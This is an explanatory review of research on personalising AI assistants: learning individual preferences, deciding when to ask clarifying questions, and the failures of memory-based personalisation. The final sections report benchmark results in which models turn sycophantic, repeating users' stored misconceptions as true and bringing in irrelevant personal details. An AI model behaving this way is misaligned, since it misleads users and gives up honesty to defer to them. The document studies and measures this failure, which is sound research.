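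*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on a much more varied population. Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, so 8,192 different users were possible. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the method correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

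Barreto and colleagues also tried adapting a model whose features came from pooled training. With ten comparisons from each new user, the adapted model did no better than one that ignored the user. Knowing who gave each answer therefore mattered both while the system was learning the shared directions and afterwards.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in a prompt. Both models date from 2024, and an arbitrary combination of tastes, such as liking adverbs but disliking long responses, is hard for a language model to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models can learn ordinary tastes.

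### How many people, and how different?

Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's error in training can differ from its error across the whole population. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of raters, $n$ is the number of answers from each, $A$ is how much the error varies between one rater's answers, and $B$ is how much its average varies between raters. More answers per rater shrink only the part due to $A$. The formula has the same form as the one for a user who gives four answers in one evening. Those answers share a mood, and all of one rater's answers share that rater's tastes.

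Suppose a company can afford 1,000 answers, $A$ is 4 and $B$ is 1. With 10 raters who give 100 answers each, the square root is 0.32. With 1,000 raters who give one each, it falls to 0.07. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a company should in principle recruit as many raters as it has questions. However, the formula measures how well the data represent the population, and someone who answers once reveals almost nothing about their own weights. A system that has to learn how people differ therefore still needs several answers from at least some of them.

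The raters also have to differ in the right ways. Suppose every rater gives detail and warmth equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two scores, so no number of such raters can teach the system to tell detail from warmth. Adding people who like detail and dislike warmth solves this, because their choices depend on the difference between the scores. The system can then work out both scores from their sum and difference.

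*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. Together, users' weights must span every direction that could change which response is best. It is enough for their weights to vary along every shared direction, which takes at least as many users as directions.

If the condition holds, even a simple system that always acts on its latest estimate has a limited total loss, however long it runs. If the condition fails, then for any system in a broad class there are cases where the total loss grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic growth is slow, so the total loss after a million interactions would be only about twice the loss after a thousand.

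The proof assumes a fixed set of users, a formula that describes their preferences exactly, and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best. In Kang's simulation of ten artificial users who met the condition, losses levelled off as predicted. Only data can show whether real users differ in enough directions, and by enough to matter. Kang describes the evidence so far as mixed, because some researchers find that models with no personalisation do just as well.

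### The default as a generic user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build the population default into training. Their method, P-DPO, is a personalised version of DPO. The language model receives a learned list of numbers along with each prompt, and for known user $i$ the list is

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

Here $e_0$ describes a generic user and $o_i$ is the individual's offset from it. This is the average plus a difference again, but now inside a language model. The training objective mixes two terms:

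$$\text{loss} = \alpha \times \text{loss using } e_i \;+\; (1-\alpha) \times \text{loss using } e_0$$

Training uses each comparison twice, once as the choice of the person who made it and once as the choice of an unknown user. The first use trains the model on individual preferences. The second trains $e_0$, which represents a generic user, on everybody's choices. The system assigns $e_0$ to new users until it learns more about them.

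The generic user is in effect a pooled model inside a personalised one, so it has the weakness of pooled models. Li and colleagues prove that a pooled model's predictions are further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's. In the earlier 60/40 example, the predicted share for A is 34 percentage points too low for the majority and 52 too high for the minority. P-DPO can correct this for known users, but a new user from the minority starts with a default that is closer to the majority's preferences.

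The parameter $\alpha$ works differently from the shrinkage weight $w$. Its value is the same for everyone, and a person's offset appears only in the first term, so changing $\alpha$ doesn't keep someone with four answers closer to the default than someone with 400. If P-DPO does keep people with fewer answers closer, some other part of training must be responsible, such as stopping before the offsets have fitted every answer.

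The choice of fallback matters too. PReF includes a penalty that pulls a new user's weights toward zero, but a user with weights of zero would be indifferent between all responses, unlike the average person.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a personalised model by taking a weighted average of the parameters of 16 to 29 models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. Before any feedback, every model gets equal weight. After each choice the person makes, the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shift the weights and how uncertain they are.

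After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred their personalised model to the equal mix in 92% of decided cases for summaries of radiology reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. In six pairs of simulated users, each user also preferred the model fitted to their own choices over the one fitted to the other user's. PReF's human study did not include this check.

A more aggressive method, which fitted the choices as closely as possible with no pull toward equal weights, often produced responses that the simulated users liked better. This is only limited evidence against caution, because the researchers had already removed much of the noise that caution protects against. They showed each pair in both orders and kept a choice as feedback only if the simulated user picked the same response both times. Feedback from real users isn't filtered this way.

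### Types of user and examples in the prompt

Some systems assume that users come in a few types instead of varying along continuous directions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when people belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has a minimum error that no amount of flexibility can remove, and that this error grows as the groups disagree more. Their method trains several reward models together, along with a network that sets the weight of each one for a given prompt.

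MiCRo adapts to a user by giving more weight to the reward models that predicted the user's choices well. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the first gave a 90% probability to the response the user chose, while the second gave it 30%. In the simplest setting, their weights become 75% and 25%.

MiCRo works without records of who made each choice, so it can learn from ordinary datasets. But for two of its three datasets, the researchers created the disagreement by mixing judgements made on different criteria. It is easier to detect that judgements were made on different criteria than to find groups of people who want different things.

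Another option is to put a user's past choices in the prompt and let the model adapt without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stays wrong about some new users even with unlimited choices to learn from.

How often someone chooses an option doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. If they prefer A to B by 1 unit, they choose A 46 percentage points more often than B. If they prefer it by 4 units, the difference is 96 points, only about twice as large. The simplified transformer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, so it can't convert both differences into the correct preference strengths. Sun and colleagues propose also recording how long people take to answer, because a quick choice suggests a strong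 preference.

Response times could well be useful, but Sun and colleagues' proof shows less than they claim. They call the task fundamentally impossible even for expressive transformers, yet their theorem covers only a one-layer network with restricted parameters. In the same setting, logistic regression, which PReF and Barreto and colleagues use to fit a new user, would recover the right weights from enough varied choices. The choices therefore contain the information that the simplified network can't extract.

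### Does the personal part add anything?

A personalised model can beat an ordinary one without learning anything about individuals, because training on more relevant data may improve the shared part. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by splitting each user's weights:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)\, V\, (\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

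The population part, $\bar{w}$, is the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from it. During training, a penalty shrinks each deviation toward zero. After training, setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributed.

Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights, so a single direction can represent both a person who likes warmth (a positive weight) and one who dislikes it (a negative weight). LoRe needs a second direction for coldness.

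Eldagla and colleagues first applied the method to 200 English-speaking participants from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. It correctly predicted about 67% of the choices it wasn't trained on, compared with 64% for the existing reward model it started from. All of the improvement came from the shared part, since removing the personal part changed accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the 0.19-point spread between repeated fits.

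The penalty wasn't hiding a benefit, because removing it made no difference. Nor did the personal part help the participants with the most data.

A different test using PRISM led to the same conclusion. The researchers predicted each person's choices using that person's own direction, and then using another participant's, chosen at random. On average, the predictions were equally good. If the system had learned something individual, swapping the directions should have made its predictions worse. This fits the result from *PEBS*, in which correcting for how individuals use the rating scale barely changed which responses they were predicted to prefer.

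Eldagla and colleagues also tested the cold start, where the model is applied to people it wasn't trained on. They trained the model on 140 people from Community Alignment, then kept the shared part fixed and fitted a personal part for each of 60 new people.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population part only | With personal part | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
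| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personalising never helped. With five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but this drop is no larger than the spread across the three runs, so it's only weak evidence of harm. If the loss is real, the penalty was probably too weak to keep the system from fitting noise when people had given so few answers.

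### Could the method have missed real differences?

A method that can't detect individual preferences would find none even if they existed, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences and tested whether their method could recover them.

In the first check, 60 simulated users judged the same responses according to different tastes. A direction shared by all users predicted 52% of choices, barely better than guessing, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Using another user's direction lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average over four runs.

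The second check used real responses from PRISM. The researchers chose a direction, removed people's existing preferences along it, and made half the users favour it and half oppose it. With only 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong personal preference of this kind.

The planted preferences were much stronger than most real differences are likely to be. People who differ only slightly would be far harder to tell apart using 15 comparisons. Even in the simulation, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction rather than someone else's.

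Neither check tests whether $e(x, y)$ contains the information needed to represent real people's preferences. The researchers planted preferences as directions in $e(x, y)$, so it was certain to represent them. But $e(x, y)$ came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between individuals, and Barreto and colleagues found that features from pooled training were useless for adapting to new users. If that reward model had discarded the qualities people disagree about, the method would still pass both checks but find nothing in real data.

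The formula also uses the same weights for a person on every topic. If someone wants long explanations of history and short answers about trains, the two could cancel out and hide a real preference about detail. Noise makes a person's preferences even harder to learn, as the repeated ratings in PRISM suggest. Sorensen and colleagues found that people's past ratings of toxicity and political questions helped predict their later ones, so people clearly do differ in some judgements.

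Eldagla and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no reliable benefit from their method with these datasets and this reward model. Their result is still stronger evidence about real users than the successes with simulated users, because real people made the choices and the test isolated the personal part.

### A bug in the evidence for LoRe

LoRe's published results seemed to show that real people's choices support this kind of personalisation. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found that it formatted each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a Python list, inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences.

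Once both responses had the same format, LoRe's accuracy on unseen choices fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the formatting bug affected the published accuracies.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones, 3 points below the existing reward model. It did better with one shared direction than with several, because it could memorise less. Shared directions might still work. The bug is no reason to doubt the results for PReF or reward features, which came from other researchers' code, but those results rest mainly on simulated users.

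Swapping users' weights would have exposed the problem in LoRe, because a model that relies on punctuation predicts just as well with another user's weights. The check is also cheap and quick. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on graphics processors for their whole project, and each fit took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

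## When should the AI ask instead of guessing?

So far the assistant has used only the answers it already had, but it can also ask for more. Every question takes the user's time, and the assistant usually learns less from later answers than from earlier ones. A question is worth asking if the answer should improve the assistant's decision enough to justify the time it takes.

### What a question is worth

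A query's value is

$$\text{value} = \underbrace{E[\text{result of the best action after the answer}] - \text{expected result of the best action now}}_{\text{expected improvement}} - \text{cost of asking}$$

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to assistants built on language models. For each possible answer to a question, the assistant works out what it would do next, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question with the highest value, or acts if no question's value is above zero.

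In the detail example, the shrinkage formula gives an expected squared error of $400/(n+4)$ after $n$ answers. Suppose each question bothers the user as much as 5 units of squared error would.

| Question | Error before | Error after | Improvement | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 2nd | 80 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 5th | 50 | 44.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6th | 44.4 | 40 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
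| 17th | 20 | 19 | 1 | −4 |

The assistant should ask five questions and then act. The user whose four answers average 80 should therefore get one more.

If half of the noise comes from the user's mood that evening, as in the earlier example, a second question on the same evening removes only 5 units of error instead of 13.3, and a third removes 2.3. In that case, the assistant should ask once or twice and save its other questions for another day.

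Higher stakes justify more questions. If the assistant will use the same setting for ten reports, each unit of error matters ten times as much, and it should ask 24 questions instead of five. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving an agent two guessing games with the same penalty per question but different rewards, 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for diagnosing the right disease. In the diagnosis game, the agent kept asking for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped.

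The rule depends on the accuracy of the assistant's estimates. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty for asking a question to its highest level, their agent scored −0.96, while one that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, an agent following the rule shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so this agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves, and nobody measured how much questions bother people.

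### When an answer is worth nothing

If we set aside the time and trouble of asking, a question can't make a well-reasoned decision worse on average, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. But the question may not improve the decision either.

Suppose a user is 80% likely to be a pharmacist, and the assistant should keep the dosage warning until it is more than 98% sure that they are one. Answering "yes" to "Do you work in health care?" would raise the probability to only 95%. The assistant would include the warning whatever the user said, so the question would not be useful, even though the answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty.

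Even a perfectly reliable answer would be worth only 0.8 units here, because it could only prevent an unnecessary warning. The assistant already avoids the much greater harm of leaving out a necessary warning. High stakes therefore justify more questions mainly when there is no safe default, such as when the assistant must choose between two medicines that are each dangerous for some people.

Two questions can also be useful together even when neither is useful alone. If a second, independent clue favoured "pharmacist" as strongly as the first, the probability would reach 98.9% and the assistant could drop the warning. An assistant that considers only one question at a time would ask neither. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that their method, REVOIR, looks only one step ahead. This causes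 no trouble in the detail example, because each question there is worth less than the one before.

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that a robot that works this way should stop when the burden of even its best question outweighs the information it is expected to provide. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) report that, with simulated users, this rule ended the questioning at close to the best time. But these tests treated information as the benefit, so they can't show whether the answers improved any decision. Judged by information gain, the question about health care could look well worth asking.

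Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, REVOIR was about as accurate as the version that maximised information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Those two versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

In a second test, the assistant planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as preferring non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. Showing it examples of other users' preferences raised the share satisfied to 56% for unfamiliar users.

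### Choosing the question

A good comparison divides the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If eight descriptions of a user are equally likely and the user's answers are reliable, three such comparisons identify the right one, leaving four descriptions, then two, then one. Ruling out one description at a time could take seven comparisons.

People's answers are noisy, so the comparison should also be easy to judge. Suppose again that half the population wants a detail level of 20 and half wants 80. The two groups prefer different drafts when comparing 49 with 51, but hardly anyone can tell those drafts apart. If the score gap is 0.1, one answer moves the assistant from 50% to 52% sure of which group the user is in. Drafts at 20 and 80 might have a gap of 3, and one answer would then make it 95% sure.

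An easy question reveals nothing about a user if everybody would answer it the same way, such as whether they prefer a clear response to a garbled one. It also helps if the options differ mainly in one respect, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* favours such comparisons by penalising them less. If two drafts differ in length, tone and layout, the assistant can't tell which difference the user was responding to.

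Open questions can reveal things that no comparison would. The screen-reader user could choose between many pairs of drafts with no chance to mention the screen reader, but might mention it immediately if asked "Is there anything I should know about how you read this?"

The value of an open question is harder to calculate, because the user could say anything. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. REVOIR has a language model list several things the user might want and write the answer the user would give in each case. Because these answers cover only the needs on the list, REVOIR probably undervalues questions that could reveal something unexpected.

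### UserAlign: a few comparisons for one response

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, describe a method called UserAlign, which finds the response a user likes best from a fixed pool. It works as follows:

1. Generate 20 text responses, or 40 images, and turn each into a list of numbers.
2. Find the user weights that best explain the choices so far, and keep a set of all the weights that are still plausible.
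3. Take the response that scores highest under the best-fitting weights. Then find the rival that could beat it by the largest margin under any plausible weights.
4. If that margin is below a chosen threshold, stop and return the current favourite.
5. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two, discard all weights that contradict the answer, and return to step 2.

The AI can decide when to stop asking by the same logic it uses to value a query. It should stop when no other option is plausibly much better than the current best one, because further answers then can't improve the choice by much.

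Step 5 assumes every answer is free of noise. A more cautious version allows for mistakes and guarantees a nearly best response with high probability, but it needs many more comparisons. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session. But a user who makes mistakes in 10% of comparisons has a 65% chance of making at least one in ten comparisons, and a single mistake causes Step 5 to discard the user's true weights.

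When a user's answers contradict each other, there may be no plausible weights left. UserAlign then keeps only the best-fitting weights. Under those weights, no other option can beat the favourite, so UserAlign stops asking, even though the contradictions show that the user's answers are unreliable.

Pădurean and colleagues tested the method on simulated users and 960 people. Half of the people chose according to their own tastes, and the others played a persona. The table shows how often people using their own tastes preferred the selected response to the one the model would normally give.

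| Task | Comparisons | Response picked at random | Learning from random comparisons | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Asking for a few comparisons clearly helped, but choosing them carefully added much less. The standard errors are about 3 to 4 points, so the differences between the last two columns for images could easily be due to chance. The 9-point difference for food is stronger evidence, though it is still less than two standard errors of the difference.

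The gains also shrank as people answered more questions. Five comparisons raised the success rate for food from 44% to 79%, and five more added only 7 percentage points. Sessions took seven and a half minutes on average, which is a long time to spend on one dinner idea. UserAlign starts again with each new request, so the time spent on one doesn't help with later ones.

As in PReF's human study, no participant compared the response chosen for them with one chosen for someone else, so some responses may have won because they appeal to most people.

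### T-POP: learning while answering

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, spread the questions over ordinary use. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small reward model for each user. When choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), it calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{language model's probability} + \omega \times \text{learned reward}$$

For every request, T-POP writes two responses. It builds the first from the highest-scoring tokens. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the two gives more information about their preferences. The user picks one, and T-POP retrains the reward model on all the choices so far. The user gets a usable answer each time but has to read two responses to get it.

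The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the learned preference steers the writing. Results were best when $\omega$ was about 1 and got worse at 2 and 5, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the system optimising for reward over coherent writing.

GPT-4o simulated all the users, who each wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting responses. Scores from a separate reward model rose quickly over the first 20 comparisons and peaked between 40 and 60. They then levelled off or fell slightly, possibly because T-POP had begun to fit past choices too closely. On average, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet, the strongest competing method.

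When a user can state a preference in one word, asking for it is faster than inferring it from twenty comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often each method's responses suited the stated preference better than unpersonalised responses did. For conciseness, putting the preference in the prompt won 88% of the time on average, the same as T-POP, which learns from comparisons. T-POP won more often for the other three preferences and had higher reward scores for all four. Comparisons make most sense when users can recognise what they like but can't describe it.

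Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's answers at random.

| Answers reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 10% | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Reward model not trained | 0.451 |

They conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, and that its performance falls sharply once more than half of the answers are wrong. But answers with a 50% chance of being reversed are random, and oddly, T-POP still kept more than three quarters of its improvement over the untrained model at that level. Even with 90% reversed, it beat the untrained model. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than the user's choices. Using another user's answers, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would help to test this.

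### Asking about what divides people

A system can also give every new user the same short questionnaire. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used one to predict which values a person sees in social media posts. The values came from the Schwartz system, a psychological theory whose current version has 19 basic values, including humility, tradition and achievement. People disagree about which values a post expresses; one may see a post about invisible disabilities as a call for humility, while another doesn't.

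To choose the questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for all 19 values. They found the 25 main patterns of disagreement, which accounted for 86% of the variation between raters, and took the most extreme item from each. Then 1,079 people answered these 25 questions and each rated 30 other posts. For each value, a statistical model predicted a person's rating from their 25 answers and from a language model's estimates of the ratings people would agree on.

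The researchers measured how similarly two sets of ratings ranked the values in a post. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high consensus | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

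The personalised model agreed with people 66% more closely than people agreed with each other, but most of this advantage came from predicting the consensus well. Personalising raised agreement by 14%, from 0.294 to 0.334. This evidence is more persuasive than a simulation because it comes from real people.

However, this wasn't a clean test of a cold start, because the posts were new but the model's training data included the same people's ratings of other posts. The 25 answers could help the model identify someone in its training data, so they may reveal less about a new user than the result suggests. The study also measured how people interpret posts, which may differ from what they want an AI to do.

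### Do chatbots ask enough questions?

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 language models could discover a new user's preferences and adapt their answers. They turned ten existing benchmarks, from competition mathematics to social reasoning, into conversations with simulated users. Each user had hidden preferences about how to explain the answer, such as how much jargon to use. The models answered under three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with a full list of the user's preferences.

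In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), responses fitted the user worse after the model asked questions than when it gave a generic answer, though six of these losses were tiny. Each combination is an average over many conversations, so 29.0% is not the share of conversations that went badly. Even the best combination achieved only about 40% of the improvement that the full list of preferences made possible.

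A good decision-maker can ignore an unhelpful answer, so these losses suggest that the models misused the answers they received. Li and colleagues think the models overcorrected and changed parts of the response that were already fine. A chatbot that asks one question and then rewrites its whole response around the answer can over-personalise on that point while missing the user's other preferences.

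The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, despite instructions to find out what the user wanted. Asking more questions was associated with better results overall. However, requiring models to ask two, four or eight questions helped with social reasoning but made responses fit users worse in mathematics and science. Simply requiring chatbots to ask more questions would therefore not be enough.

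Personalising also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of problems correctly with no information about the user, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss occurred without any questions, so it came mainly from tailoring answers to the preferences. An assistant that decides whether to ask based only on how well the response will suit the user doesn't account for this loss of accuracy.

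These results depend on language models to play the users, choose their preferences and grade the responses, and simulated users can be poor substitutes for people. When human annotators checked which preferences mattered for a given problem, the automatic labels appear to have matched the majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbots also date from 2025 or earlier, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar reluctance in GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions when they set it to reason at length. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check what the user meant.

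### Asking first or correcting later

Sometimes the easiest way to ask what a user wants is to show them a draft. The assistant can write a response at a detail level of 65 and let the user say "shorter". If the guess was right, the user has nothing extra to do, and if it was wrong, the assistant learns from the correction.

When deciding whether to ask, REVOIR compares what it would learn from a question with what it would learn from a correction. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the assistant's answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods asked more questions than they had without corrections.

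Correcting a wrong guess works when users can see the mistake and easily undo it. Someone can shorten a long report in seconds, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't notice that the assistant left it out. Someone with kidney disease may take ibuprofen on the assistant's advice before discovering that the advice was wrong for them, so the assistant should ask about medical conditions before recommending the drug.

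## What goes wrong when an AI relies too much on a user's profile?

An assistant with accurate information about a user still has to decide when to use it. Many chatbots now store facts about their users and add them to later prompts, often without estimating how reliable each fact is or which questions it is relevant to. In tests, assistants with such memories bring up personal details unrelated to the question, and some repeat a user's mistaken belief as if it were true. Collecting more answers from the user reduces errors caused by noise, but it doesn't fix these errors. Training on users' approval can also make a model too deferential, even if it stores nothing about them.

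### How a remark turns into evidence

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, give the example of a user who learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye, which is false. Suppose the user mentions this to an assistant, which corrects it. A month later, the user asks whether astronauts can see the Great Wall. A typical memory system works like this:

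1. **Extraction.** A language model picks out facts about the user from the first conversation, such as "learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space".
2. **Storage.** The system saves each fact as a short piece of text.
3. **Retrieval.** When the new question arrives, the system looks for stored facts that resemble it.
4. **Injection.** The system puts those facts in the prompt alongside the question, and the model answers.

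Many products skip retrieval and add the whole list of memories to every conversation.

When a memory system extracts information from a conversation, it can leave out the correction of a user's mistake. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one supported by the misconception. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it saw only what the memory system Mem0 had extracted. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%, so false facts swayed the model much less than dubious moral principles did.

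Mem0 mostly stores what the user says, so the rate was nearly the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate dropped to 6.9%. Zep, which also stores some of what the assistant says, did better when the assistant had objected (15.7%) than when it had agreed (24.8%). In the Great Wall example, a system like Mem0 would probably store the school lesson but not the correction.

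Retrieval selects memories by how closely they resemble the question, so it can pick one that is on topic but shouldn't affect the answer. *OP-Bench* found that memory systems also returned memories for questions unrelated to them. Once a memory was in the prompt, models gave its text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weight a model puts on each word in its internal calculations, which is only a rough guide to what caused its answer.

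Finally, the model has to work out what the memory is evidence of. The school lesson is good evidence of what the user believes but weak evidence of what astronauts can see, because people can learn popular myths at school. Models often treat evidence that a user believes something as evidence that it is true. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without any user information, but only 56% to 63% with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The share of answers that matched the user's misleading memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%.

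Giving the model the whole earlier dialogue instead of extracted memories was about as harmful, with 62% of answers correct, so extraction can't be the only cause. This result differs from what Bensal and colleagues found with GPT-5.2, possibly because these dialogues contained no correction to preserve. For three memory systems tested with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, more than 60% of errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory.

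A memory can mislead even if it is accurate and relevant. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions whose retrieved memories were both, and accuracy still fell from 96% without memory to 77% with it. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. In their example, knowing that the user is a cardiologist justifies explaining a new guideline in technical language, but not recommending the treatment the user favours when the patient's test results support another.

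### How often do assistants misuse memories?

*OP-Bench* contains 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users. Some are unrelated to the user, such as a question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS for someone who loves cooking. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references on these questions. With four memory systems, its score fell to between 38 and 78. Other questions were about events that never happened. Real memories made the model worse at rejecting these invented events, lowering its score from 68 to between 22 and 27.

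Across six models, overall scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. Systems that built a more elaborate picture of the user tended to do worse than ones that only looked up similar passages. But an assistant without memories scores almost perfectly for not mentioning personal details because it has none to mention. The overall averages are also hard to interpret, because weighting the categories equally doesn't reproduce all of them, and neither does weighting them by their number of questions.

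*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 items, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories. Two hundred items tested whether memories from one part of the user's life would leak into an unrelated answer, and another 200 tested whether stored beliefs made the model sycophantic. The remaining 100 needed a memory for a good answer, so a model couldn't do well on all the items by ignoring every memory.

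| Model | Irrelevant memory leaked | Sycophantic | Failed to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o avoided most leaks but often failed to use memories that would have helped, so it under-personalised more than it over-personalised on irrelevant topics. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost never missed a helpful memory. A model can therefore reduce one error without making the other much worse.

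These rates are far higher than a user should expect in ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably caused failures, then kept the ones that also caused failures in other models. When they paired each question with memories from a different item, leaks fell by a factor of 2 to 12. So most failures depended on the specific combinations the search selected.

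The scoring raises the rates further. Each model answered the leakage and sycophancy questions three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the question. If each answer had an independent 30% chance of being bad, a model would fail 66% of the questions. A model with the median leakage rate of 53% could have leaked in as few as 18% of its answers, if each failed question had only one bad answer. The test of helpful memories used only one answer per question, so the columns in the table aren't directly comparable.

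### Which does more damage, a profile or past conversations?

A profile summarises who the user is, whereas retrieved memories are pieces of earlier conversations. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving 13 models a profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. Some profiles came from Reddit posts and others were invented, while all the past conversations were synthetic.

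The table averages their results across the 13 models. Higher scores mean that the model's behaviour changed less.

| Measure (out of 100) | No user information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Profiles did more damage than past conversations on all three measures. The comparison slightly favours past conversations, because the system used them only when it decided a question needed them, whereas it always included the profile. This is probably one reason past conversations caused so few irrelevant remarks. Making the system decide whether it needs the profile too might be an easy improvement.

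When given a profile, models varied widely in how well they avoided irrelevant details. GPT-5.4-mini scored 97, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. Adding a profile did less harm to accuracy, reducing it by at most 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

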